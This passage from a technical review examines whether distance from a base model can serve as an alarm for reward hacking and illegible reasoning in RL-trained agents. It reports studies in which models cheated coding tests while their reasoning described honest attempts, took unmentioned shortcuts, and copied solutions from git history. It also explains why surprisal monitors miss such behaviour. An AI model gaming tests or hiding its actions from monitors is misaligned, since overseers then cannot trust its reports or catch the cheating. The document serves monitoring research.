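A few dozen to a few hundred tokens thus account for nearly all the improvement. The base model's substitutes were mostly sensible and would often have seemed interchangeable with the originals, but the solutions still went wrong. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so no single token choice was responsible.

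The size of the shift a monitor reports depends on whether it sums or averages its per-token scores. Suppose RL moves 280 two-way choices from 50–50 to 90–10 in an answer of 3,600 tokens. Each adds 0.37 nats of KL, for a total of about 103 nats but an average of only 0.03 nats per token. The total seems very large and the average negligible, though the model has only become better at mathematics. If RL can build a better solution out of such small choices, it could presumably build a harmful plan the same way. The experiments don't test that, since they only measure whether answers are correct.

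### RL text can be less surprising than the base model's own

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured how likely a base model is to produce the output of its RL-trained version. They picked two AIME 2024 problems at random, had Qwen2.5-7B and a SimpleRL version of it write 16 answers to each, and computed the perplexity of all the answers under the base model. The RL answers fell in the lower part of the base model's own range, meaning that they resembled the answers the base model was most likely to write.

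Two problems is a very small sample, but *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on a subset of MATH500, a set of competition problems. As training went on, the base model assigned more probability to the text from each new checkpoint, while the trained model assigned less probability to the base model's own answers, including the correct ones.

The two results fit together once one averages surprisal over the policy's output:

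$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[-\ln\pi_0]=H(\pi)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, the average surprisal of its text under itself. The base model's own text averages $H(\pi_0)$. RL text is therefore less surprising than base-model text whenever

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\;<\;H(\pi_0)-H(\pi)$$

which means that training has removed more randomness than it has added distance. Suppose the base model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and RL raises the more likely one to 0.95. The average surprisal falls from 0.61 to 0.40 nats, although the KL divergence is 0.20. If RL raises the *less* likely token to 0.95 instead, the average surprisal goes up to 1.16.

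An alarm for high surprisal may go off less often on the trained model than on the base model. If an operator sets the threshold so that 1% of the base model's answers exceed it, the trained model's answers could stay below it almost all the time, and the operator would learn little from the lack of alarms about what RL had changed. The log-ratio avoids this problem because it subtracts the policy's own surprisal.

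Behaviour can change a good deal in this direction. The Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others in ordinary prose. Nguyen and colleagues saw code solutions to Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, steadily disappear during RL. Code was at first more accurate than prose on Minerva, but prose had worked better on the training problems. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss to the same process that concentrates a model on its most likely solutions.

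That process follows from how RL samples. In the basic policy-gradient method, the expected push from a response $y$ with advantage $A(y)$ (how much better it scored than average) is

$$A(y)\,\pi(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)$$

The factor $\pi(y)$ appears because the model learns only from responses it produces. With eight samples per problem, as in Yue and colleagues' training runs, a solution that the model finds once in a thousand attempts turns up less than 1% of the time. If all eight samples are wrong, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This keeps RL close to what the base model already does, even without a KL penalty.

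Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't always lower surprisal. The command-line agents that Zhu and colleagues studied took slightly *more* surprising actions after RL. Training recipes also differ in their effect on entropy. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash?* that after RL, some models' token choices were more random on average while their final answers were more uniform. An operator would have to measure the direction of these changes for each agent.

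### New solutions from longer training

If RL only selected among behaviors the base model already has, a very large distance would be a bad sign. Researchers test whether RL does only this with pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. On one set of training problems, Yue and colleagues found that RL raised success on a single attempt from 9.9% to 42.5%, but lowered success within 256 attempts from 67.2% to 64.3%. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the SimpleRL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

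The main counterexample is ProRL, a recipe for unusually long RL runs on a wide range of tasks. Its developers reported that it produced new reasoning abilities. Wu and colleagues checked its models question by question, allowing a thousand to several thousand attempts per question on most tasks. Of about 3,400 questions, the second version of ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48 that its starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that its starting model solved. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised single-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but the starting model also reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzles, ProRL's first version kept an advantage up to the largest number of attempts compared.

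So a minority of the solutions are new. ProRL's "base" model had already learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger RL-trained model, so these results are weak evidence about distance from ordinary human text.

A policy that learns to solve a new problem needn't move far from the starting model, either. If the starting model fails a problem 4,096 times in a row, we can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than about once in 1,400 attempts. By the bound on rare events, a policy that solved the problem every time would be at least ln 1,400, or about 7.2 nats, from the starting model on that problem. That is a small part of the total distance that the token measurements suggest for a long answer, so a new ability might not stand out.

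Wu and colleagues' perplexity measurements support the same conclusion. They scored DeepSeek-R1's solutions to olympiad problems under the starting model and ProRL. For problems that only ProRL solved, the perplexity was 1.41 under the starting model and 1.28 under ProRL. For problems that only the starting model solved, it was 1.17 under the starting model and 1.25 under ProRL. The starting model assigned lower probability to the first group of solutions than ProRL did, but a perplexity of 1.41 is only 0.34 nats per token. However, DeepSeek-R1 wrote these solutions, and ProRL's own might score differently.

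### What replaced the KL penalty

One original purpose of the KL penalty was to keep the model's text within the range where a learned reward model is valid. This matters less when a program checks the answer. DAPO dropped the penalty, and Yue and colleagues did the same in their experiments "to avoid constraining model learning". When they added a weak penalty back, single-attempt success stayed about the same, but success within 128 attempts was much lower.

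Surprisingly, a policy penalised for leaving the base model loses more of the base model's solutions. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the divergence. The divergence is averaged over what the policy does, so it rises little when the policy stops producing some solutions. If a policy drops half of the base model's solutions, by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The penalty may even favour the most typical solution.

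What remains in DAPO is *clipping*, which compares the policy with its own previous version. For each token, let $\rho$ be the new probability divided by the old one. Training maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)$$

where clip forces $\rho$ into the given range. Once a good token has become $1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ times as likely, raising it further earns nothing in that round. A common setting is 0.2, while DAPO uses a higher upper limit, such as 0.28, to give rare tokens more room.

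Clipping limits how fast a model moves away from its base model, but not how far it can eventually go. With a limit of 28% per round, a token's probability could rise from 1% to 90% in 19 rounds, and with a limit of 20% it would need 25. The limit also doesn't always hold. Nguyen and colleagues found that on answers outside the current training batch, the ratios left the permitted range more and more often as training continued. ProRL kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference with a newer checkpoint, so the penalty didn't limit the total distance from the original model either.

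According to a June 2026 post by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), most open frontier pipelines, including those of DeepSeek and Kimi, still have a KL-style penalty term, and nobody outside the closed laboratories knows what those laboratories use. An operator who buys an agent therefore can't assume that its training kept it near any reference model.

### Reasoning that stops reading like human language

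A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought (CoT), before it answers. RLVR usually scores only the final answer, so nothing in the reward keeps the steps readable. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a forum post about hard-to-read CoT, quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A useful measure of distance from the base model should detect text like this.

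*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), the best-known survey, is less solid than it first looked. It compared 14 models and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsense phrases and stray foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Claude models were much more legible. Illegibility rose with the difficulty of the question, and cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible lowered accuracy by 53%, which suggests that the illegible text helped the models reach their answers.

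In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the R1 part of the study with the same code and 100 science questions, but on a different company's servers. The average illegibility score (higher is worse) dropped from 4.31 to 2.28, and no answer scored above 5, whereas a fifth of the original answers had scored 7 or more. The new answers were also more accurate, especially on questions where the original reasoning had been gibberish, so the first company had probably set the model up incorrectly. Jose agreed that this undermined some of the paper's claims, but still found the evidence that models make some use of illegible text interesting.

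A monitor could still have detected a problem here, because near-random tokens have very high surprisal under any working language model. The alarm would have been correct, but the fault would have been in the server rather than in what the model had learned through RL.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on that server. It compared reasoning traces from 12 models and found that traces from the best-performing models were among the least useful to weaker models that read them. But being hard for a weaker model to use is different from being unlike human language. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes how difficult it is to get a language model to grade illegibility reliably.

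Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tried to pin the idea down. They assume that there is a fixed distribution $P$ of human prompts, reasoning and answers, and define a model's *language drift* as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

They prove that RLVR allows this drift to grow without limit, because a model can write anything before a correct answer. Drift under SFT is limited, because SFT pulls the model towards a fixed set of demonstrations. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

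That last theorem doesn't show that high reward requires unreadable text. Suppose people answer a question correctly half the time. A model that is right 99% of the time has a drift of at least 1.6 nats, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has at least 2.8. The drift grows without limit as the model's accuracy approaches 100%, even if all its reasoning is in plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that if reasoning that used to lead people to wrong answers now leads to right ones, its words have changed their meaning. That may happen on some tasks.

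They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with both DAPO and SFT and five random seeds each. They couldn't compute the drift, so they measured legibility instead. Three other small models read a growing fraction of each trace, without seeing the question, and predicted the answer that the model that wrote it would give.

| Model | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after SFT | RL legibility minus SFT legibility |
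|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

The last column is the area between the two legibility curves. RL made reasoning harder to follow than SFT did in Llama and Gemma, even when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints of similar accuracy. In Qwen, RL made almost no difference. Base Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its answer instead of inventing another question. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a task forces a model to find new behaviour. For Llama and Gemma, RL runs that differed only in their random seed were also worse than SFT runs at reading each other's reasoning, so each RL run seems to have drifted in a different direction.

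This fits the earlier measurements, which mostly come from Qwen models on mathematics, where RL mainly sharpens what the model already does. But the evidence covers only three models and one dataset, and Qwen differs from the other two models in more than how new the task was. SFT also taught the models to copy worked solutions with step-by-step arithmetic, which would make an answer easy to guess.

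### Does surprisal track legibility?

There is a decent argument that distance from the base model should work as a warning signal. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* attributes the readability of chains of thought to pretraining, which gives models a prior towards natural language. If so, that prior no longer applies to text to which the base model assigns very low probability.

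Sullivan and Koller didn't compare their legibility scores with surprisal under the starting models, and their drift measure can't substitute for surprisal because it averages over human text rather than the model's output. If a model writes like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half, its language drift is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even though the gibberish has enormous surprisal. A model that always writes the single most typical human solution drifts a lot because it no longer covers the others, but its output would have very low surprisal.

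Surprisal probably works for detecting word salad. Private shorthand is harder to detect because a base model picks up patterns from its context. If an agent uses "vantage" to mean some step in a proof, the base model may assign the word low probability the first few times and then predict it easily, while a person who starts reading halfway through won't understand it.

Distance from the base model could miss ordinary words whose meanings have shifted. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, a Llama model conflates the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. The words are all common, and the error is in what they refer to. Distance can also raise false alarms. DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning, and a base model might assign a low probability to each switch, but a bilingual reader could follow it.

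Surprisal would probably detect the crudest illegibility but miss some of the kinds that mislead a reader. All three starting models have open weights, so scoring Sullivan and Koller's traces under them would be an easy way to test this.

### Penalties that reach the reasoning

In *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of UK AISI tested a KL penalty, which is similar to training on the distance score to keep an agent's reasoning close to readable text. They trained Olmo-3-32B on coding problems that it could solve honestly less than 2% of the time. The prompt described three ways to cheat the tests and asked the model not to use them. The model learned to cheat anyway, with or without the penalty.

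Without the penalty, the model's reasoning generally discussed the cheat. With the penalty, the reasoning was consistently less faithful across three random seeds, and it often described an honest attempt before the model submitted a cheat. In Qwen2.5-32B, the penalty raised the share of unfaithful reasoning from about 70% to nearly 100%. The penalty contributed only 2–3% of the training loss.

UK AISI's preferred explanation is that the model could cheat without writing about it, so mentioning cheating earned no extra reward. The penalty then removed the sentences that mentioned it because they were unlikely under the reference model. The reasoning was closer to the reference in the unfaithful runs than in the faithful ones, so a monitor that scored only the reasoning would have rated the more deceptive transcripts as more normal.

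Applying the penalty to the submitted code but not to the reasoning roughly halved the unfaithfulness. A small extra penalty for reasoning that didn't match the action removed nearly all of it, although the researchers worry that a model could learn to game the judgement of whether the two match, too. The setting was narrow, with three fixed cheats that worked on every problem, and the researchers are unsure how often production training meets the same conditions.

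In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on October 13, 2026, Google described a related case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning during a training run. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This penalty targeted shortcuts rather than distance from a reference model, so it differs from UK AISI's. In both cases, though, training changed what the reasoning disclosed without stopping the behaviour, which is a good reason to log distance on the reasoning and keep it out of the reward.

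## Detection experiments: finding known misbehaviour

An alarm has to identify individual bad episodes, and average results from training can't show whether it would. To test this directly, someone could mark the reward hacks in an agent's runs, compute each action's log-ratio against the base model, and count how many hacks and how many honest actions exceed a threshold. A literature search found no such study of a language-model agent. The closest experiments either compare two models' probabilities without any known misbehaviour to detect, or look for known misbehaviour using a different score.

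### Where two models disagree most

An appendix to *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) comes closest to a log-ratio monitor. The researchers had one of two models answer prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and ran each answer through both models. They scored every token position by

$$\text{score}=\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{H_1+H_2}$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of the two models' next-token distributions. They then took the positions with the highest scores and sampled 20 short continuations from each model to see how the two would go on.

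The method mostly found differences in formatting. One model put displayed equations between double dollar signs where the other used single ones, and one wrote headings where the other used bold text. The researchers found no differences in behaviour this way that were more interesting than these.

This is unsurprising given how the score is calculated. If two models each assign 95% probability to a different token, the KL divergence is 2.6 nats and the score is 6.7. In the earlier example, where RL moves a choice from 50–50 to 90–10, the score is only 0.36. Models tend to assign high probability to a single formatting choice, so formatting rises to the top of the list with or without the division by entropy. The experiment used chat answers and had no labelled misbehaviour, so it can't give a detection rate, but it suggests that many of the highest-scoring alarms an operator sees would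 come from formatting.

An informal forum report from 2026 found that statistics of a model's own token probabilities were mostly unreliable for detecting covertly harmful actions.

Log-ratios do contain information about what training changed, if one pools enough of them. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtracted a base model's logits from those of its fine-tuned version. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and for a token $v$ in context $x$,

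$$\ln\frac{\pi(v\mid x)}{\pi_0(v\mid x)}=\Delta^{v}(x)-c(x)$$

where $\Delta^v$ is the difference in logits and $c$ is the same for every token in that context. Ranking tokens by logit difference is therefore the same as ranking them by log-ratio. Kocher and colleagues did this on ordinary web text and counted which tokens most often came near the top. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may favour "cake" slightly even in unrelated text, far too slightly to affect what it writes, but the preference shows up across thousands of contexts.

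In models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. A language model judged whether the tokens were relevant, using a description of the fine-tuning. In one test, the method also picked out a group of capitalised fragments, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents. The method audits a whole model, and an operator can't use it to tell whether the command an agent is about to run is a hack.

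### Forecasting hacks from their probability

Most of the remaining studies report an AUC (also called AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. A detector with a high AUC can still be a poor alarm. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.90 catches only about 30% of bad cases at a false-positive rate of 1%.

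In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, studied whether a model's own probabilities could serve as a warning that it was learning to cheat. The team fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on solutions that exploit flawed checking programs for coding problems, and saved checkpoints during training. The 1,200 problems covered 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem came with a checker that had one known flaw and a hint about how to exploit it. A second, secure checker tested whether the solution worked, so the labels did not depend on anyone's opinion.

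The team trained on 14 kinds of exploit and tested on 10 others. It tried to predict from the first two or three checkpoints whether the model would eventually cheat in more than 10% of its attempts at a given kind of exploit. The model eventually cheated this often in 6 of the 16 cases.

One predictor, the trend in the log-probability of example exploits, had an AUC of 0.50 with two checkpoints and 0.45 with three. The 6 positive and 10 negative cases form 60 positive-negative pairs, so an AUC of 0.45 means the predictor ranked 27 of them correctly.

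The change in a text's log-probability between two checkpoints is a log-ratio with the earlier checkpoint as the reference, so the predictor measured how fast the log-ratio of known exploits was growing. But every probability came from the model being trained, not a base model. The texts were also fixed examples placed straight after the prompt, whereas GPT-OSS normally reasons before it answers. A poor result on those texts therefore does not establish how well a monitor would perform on an agent's own actions.

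EleutherAI got much better predictions from *importance sampling*, a way to estimate the probability of a rare event without waiting for it. One samples from a second distribution $q$ in which the event is common, and then gives each sample less weight according to how much $q$ favoured it. Here the samples were opening passages of reasoning, $y_i$, which the model under study then continued:

$$\hat p(\text{exploit})=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

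The indicator $E_i$ is 1 if the continuation ends in a successful exploit and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the probability under the model being studied. If every opening were 10,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$, each weight $p/q$, which is the exponential of a log-ratio, would be 1/10,000. If a fifth of the continuations ended in a successful exploit, the estimate would then be 0.2/10,000, or one in 50,000.

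The openings have to be reasonably likely under the model being studied. To get them, the team fine-tuned a "donor" copy of the same model on exploits without reasoning, then let it reason. The donor's five-word openings had a surprisal of 15.8 nats under the studied model and led to exploits 4.1% of the time. Openings by Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a surprisal of 28.8 nats and led to exploits 0.5% of the time.

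| Predictor | AUC, two checkpoints | AUC, three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, donor copy of the same model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Importance sampling, donor from another model family | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Importance sampling, openings by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of example exploits | 0.50 | 0.45 |

EleutherAI qualifies the perfect score. Most of the negative cases came from models the team had trained on other data, so the task was largely to tell a model trained to cheat from models that weren't. Only two negatives came from the cheating model itself. The team also used supervised fine-tuning instead of RL because it took fewer resources to repeat and was more predictable, and all the exploits had a similar format. A real RL run could find an exploit that nobody had prepared openings for.

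The early estimates were also poor. At the first checkpoint, the importance sampling estimate of the exploit rate was 3 in a billion, whereas brute-force sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. Later estimates came within an order of magnitude of the true rate, although at three checkpoints they exceeded 1, the maximum possible probability.

The early underestimates arose because the model often reasoned normally and then happened to write code that exploited the flaw. Of the 56 exploits the team examined from checkpoint 15, 62.5% had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. Openings about cheating miss these exploits entirely, and a monitor that looks for strange reasoning probably would too.

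### The hacks that training finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used actual RL to test which of several available hacks a policy would exploit first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with its only reward coming from a language model that judged the answers. Such judges sometimes accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the policy already produced each hack and how often the judge accepted it. They called the product of these two rates the hack's *exposure*.

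In all 12 main runs where the policy learned to cheat, the hack it exploited first had the highest exposure. Across hacks and runs in the core experiments, exposure separated exploited from unexploited hacks with an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the judge's acceptance rate alone and 0.847 for the starting policy's own rate of producing the hack. Rules identified the hacks, and a hidden program checked the mathematics.

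If a judge accepts two hacks equally often, RL first finds the one that is more likely under the starting model. The starting model's probabilities can therefore help to forecast hacking, but a distance alarm is less likely to flag the hack that RL finds first, because that hack has lower surprisal.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the hacks to get any cheating, as control runs without planting showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Before planting, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of the 14 kinds of hack, so a policy that always produced one would be at least 9.1 nats from the starting model. An alarm could easily detect that distance over an answer of a few tokens. But when a hack made up 4% of the starting model's answers, a policy could switch to it completely at a log-ratio of only 3.2 nats. The rarer hacks might eventually emerge with longer training, so the experiment doesn't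 rule out that a distance alarm would be useful for detecting them.

This method forecasts only the first hack and does not provide a runtime score. In several runs, another hack later replaced it because the judge accepted that one more often.

### Outliers in a reward model's representation

A detector can check whether an answer as a whole resembles normal ones, rather than measure how likely its tokens are. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called InfoRM that compresses each prompt and answer into 128 or 256 numbers and predicts the reward from them. Training rewards the compressed version for predicting human preferences and penalises it for keeping anything else about the text. This *information bottleneck* should discard many of the differences in wording that make token scores noisy.

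They ran answers from the SFT model through InfoRM and recorded the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the compressed vectors. For an answer with vector $s$ from the RL-trained model, they then computed the *Mahalanobis distance*:

$$D_M(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)}$$

This measures distance in units of the normal spread in each direction. If ordinary answers vary by about 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 counts as half a unit in the first direction and five units in the second. Euclidean distance treats the two shifts alike. When Miao and colleagues tried Euclidean distance on one model and dataset, hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily.

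If the SFT vectors follow a multivariate bell curve, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution. Each answer can then be given a p-value, the probability that an SFT answer would lie at least that far out. Miao and colleagues flag an answer when its p-value is below 0.01. With 128 numbers in each vector, the squared distance of SFT answers averages 128, and about 1% exceed 168. The outlier rate, which they call MOP, is the share of RL answers flagged.

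The test covered four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. Hacked answers consistently appeared as outliers, while normal RL answers stayed close to the SFT ones. During training with an ordinary reward model, the outlier rate was low at first and then rose sharply.

GPT-4 labelled the hacks, with instructions to mark any answer that repeated itself severely, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or wandered off topic. These faults are visible in the text, so the labels are fairly believable, but the task is easier than finding a hidden exploit. A model that reads only the transcript can be bad at judging agent runs. In *BenchShield* (2026), such a model judged 40 runs with 36.4% accuracy, missing 65% of the hacks and flagging 62.5% of the legitimate runs. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a model's labels without also checking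 the grader and the record of what happened.

Repetitive text and stock refusals, both on GPT-4's list of faults, are easy to predict, so they probably have low surprisal under a base model. A likelihood monitor that flags high surprisal could miss them, while InfoRM places them far from normal answers.

The dependence on InfoRM is a concern because outliers in a standard reward model's representation did not reliably indicate hacking. Two processing steps also make the p-value less exact than it looks. Miao and colleagues remove extreme SFT answers so that the rest fit a bell curve better, and they apply a mapping that makes hacked answers easier to distinguish. More than 1% of unfiltered SFT answers might therefore exceed the threshold.

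Miao and colleagues compared their Mahalanobis distance with KL as a training penalty. On prompts that test helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the Llama2-7B model trained with the Mahalanobis penalty in 57% of comparisons and the one trained with KL in 13%. On prompts that test harmlessness, the margin was much smaller, 30% to 24%. With a standard reward model, stopping training when the outlier rate rose also worked better than a KL penalty. None of these experiments tested the two distances as alarms on the same labelled answers, a comparison that operators need and that would have been easy to run.

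InfoRM is quite different from a base-likelihood monitor on a live agent. It handles single chat answers, requires a specially trained reward model, and uses SFT answers as the reference. The SFT data was ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so "normal" here means something like an ordinary chatbot answer rather than what a person would write.

### Anomalies inside the model

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for unusual activity inside the network rather than in its text. If a model reaches its answer in an abnormal way, its activations, the numbers passed between its layers, may reveal this even when the answer looks fine. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models with a planted fault. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained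 a name from an "Alice-like" group, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The name therefore labelled each example as normal or anomalous.

The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to tell Alice-like from Bob-like prompts on hard questions with new names. An earlier version of the data used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. Adding more names made detection harder on most tasks, which suggests that some of the earlier success came from that shortcut.

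Johnston and colleagues tried many combinations of features and scores. The *local outlier factor* in the table compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. *Attribution* estimates how much altering parts of the network would change the answer. A *normalizing flow* is a second network that learns the probability density of the activations. The figures are AUCs averaged over the tasks, for detectors trained only on trusted examples.

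| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Normalizing flow, density | not listed | 0.581 |
| Normalizing flow, Mahalanobis distance | not listed | 0.737 |
| Change in the answer after rephrasing | 0.506 | not listed |

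Detector performance varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, most activation detectors did well, and some reached an AUC of 1.00. On questions about city populations, the average AUC across detectors was 0.909 for Mistral and 0.494 for Llama, although both models had learned the faulty rule. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. Even an AUC of 0.85, near the best in the table, would catch only about a fifth of bad cases at a 1% false-positive rate, under the same bell-curve assumption as before.

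The two normalizing-flow rows are the most informative for a base-model monitor. Johnston and colleagues trained the flow on the base model, before the fine-tuning that planted the fault, so the density score measures how typical an activation is of the base model. This is the closest these experiments come to a base-model likelihood, though it applies to activations and not tokens. The density score averaged 0.581. The Mahalanobis score on the same features, which measures how far an activation is from the fine-tuned model's normal examples, averaged 0.737. On addition problems the gap was much wider, 0.475 against 0.994. These results come from one model in a simple setting, but they support calibrating an alarm on the agent's own normal behaviour instead of relying on raw distance from the base model.

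Activation detectors also worked when Alice's and Bob's rules led to the same answer. For Mistral, the local outlier factor on activations scored 0.841 on those questions and 0.807 on the ones where the answers differed. A monitor that scored only the answer could not distinguish the two rules when their answers matched, since the text is identical. This could be early warning of a bad method that happens to give the right result, or evidence that the detectors were partly responding to which group of names was in the prompt. Both are probably true to some extent.

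The models answered short questions, and the fault depended on a simple cue planted by fine-tuning, so the results are weak evidence about agents that learn a hack through RL. Detectors trained on examples of hacking can get closer to that setting. *HACKTRACE* (2026) trains small classifiers on the internal states of coding agents, using 173,561 annotated coding sessions. Its labels mark attempts to take a shortcut, whether or not they succeeded. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports, from a single benchmark, that such signals often appear inside the model before they appear in its final output. These classifiers can run while the agent writes, as a distance monitor would, but someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a shortcut, and the main attraction of measuring distance was avoiding that step.

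### Comparing groups of agents

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) is also designed to find misbehaviour that nobody has described, but it compares groups of agents instead of scoring each action against a single reference. The groups might be several models on one benchmark or one model on two versions of a task. The tool shows a human reviewer what one group does unusually often.

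The tool splits each run into actions, and a language model summarises every action in two lines that leave out names of files and libraries. Searches for a function in two different codebases then get nearly the same summary. A second model turns each summary into a vector, and a standard projection places all the vectors on a flat map, so that similar actions lie close together. The tool estimates how densely each group covers each point $p$ of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups:

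$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p)$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups. The map shows areas with a high $\Delta_g$ in red, and the reviewer reads a few actions from each.

On Commit0, a benchmark where agents rewrite code removed from a software library, the map for MiniMax-M2.5 had a red cluster of commands that browse the project's history. The benchmark's makers had left the original code in that history, and the agent was copying it. After they fixed the flaw, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so a 12.5-point drop is probably two tasks out of 16, and some of these smaller drops could be chance. MiniMax-M2.5 also took nearly four times as long after the fix, which is consistent with it having skipped the work before.

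The command behind such exploits, `git log`, lists a project's past changes, and programmers run it all the time. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an instance of the same trick on another benchmark, SWE-bench, it described the command as "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after reading a report that explained the exploit. Such an ordinary command would very likely have low surprisal under a base model.

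Comparing groups works here because no single action has to be strange. On SWE-bench, the model iQuest-Coder-V1 used `git log` in 79 of its 4,006 actions, or 2%. If other models used it in 0.2% of theirs, each use would have a log-ratio of about 2.3 nats between the groups, too little for an alarm. But at that rate one would expect 8 uses, and 79 is far too many to be chance. A hack that succeeds gets repeated, which makes it visible, while harmless rare actions are mostly one-offs scattered over many kinds. Hodoscope is therefore closer to the occupancy distance from the training experiments than to a next-token score.

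Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour. They labelled actions using simple rules, such as whether the action changed a test file or used the project's history to find the solution. ImpossibleBench, shown in the middle column, consists of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
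|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Dense areas, ignoring other groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Actions spread as far apart as possible | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Outliers from the other groups' clusters | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount a reviewer had to read by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. Two methods that look for rare actions often did worse than random. Choosing actions as far apart as possible, which favours isolated ones, was worse on average in all three cases. Ranking actions by how poorly they fitted the other groups' clusters was worse on SWE-bench, even though the researchers had tuned that method with the correct labels.

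Comparing groups made a large difference on ImpossibleBench, where only 1.1% of actions were hacks. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, starting with the densest areas of one agent's own map did nearly as well, because the hack was common there. Removing the summaries moved the first hit on SWE-bench from position 3 to position 31, which fits the worry that differences in wording obscure differences in behaviour.

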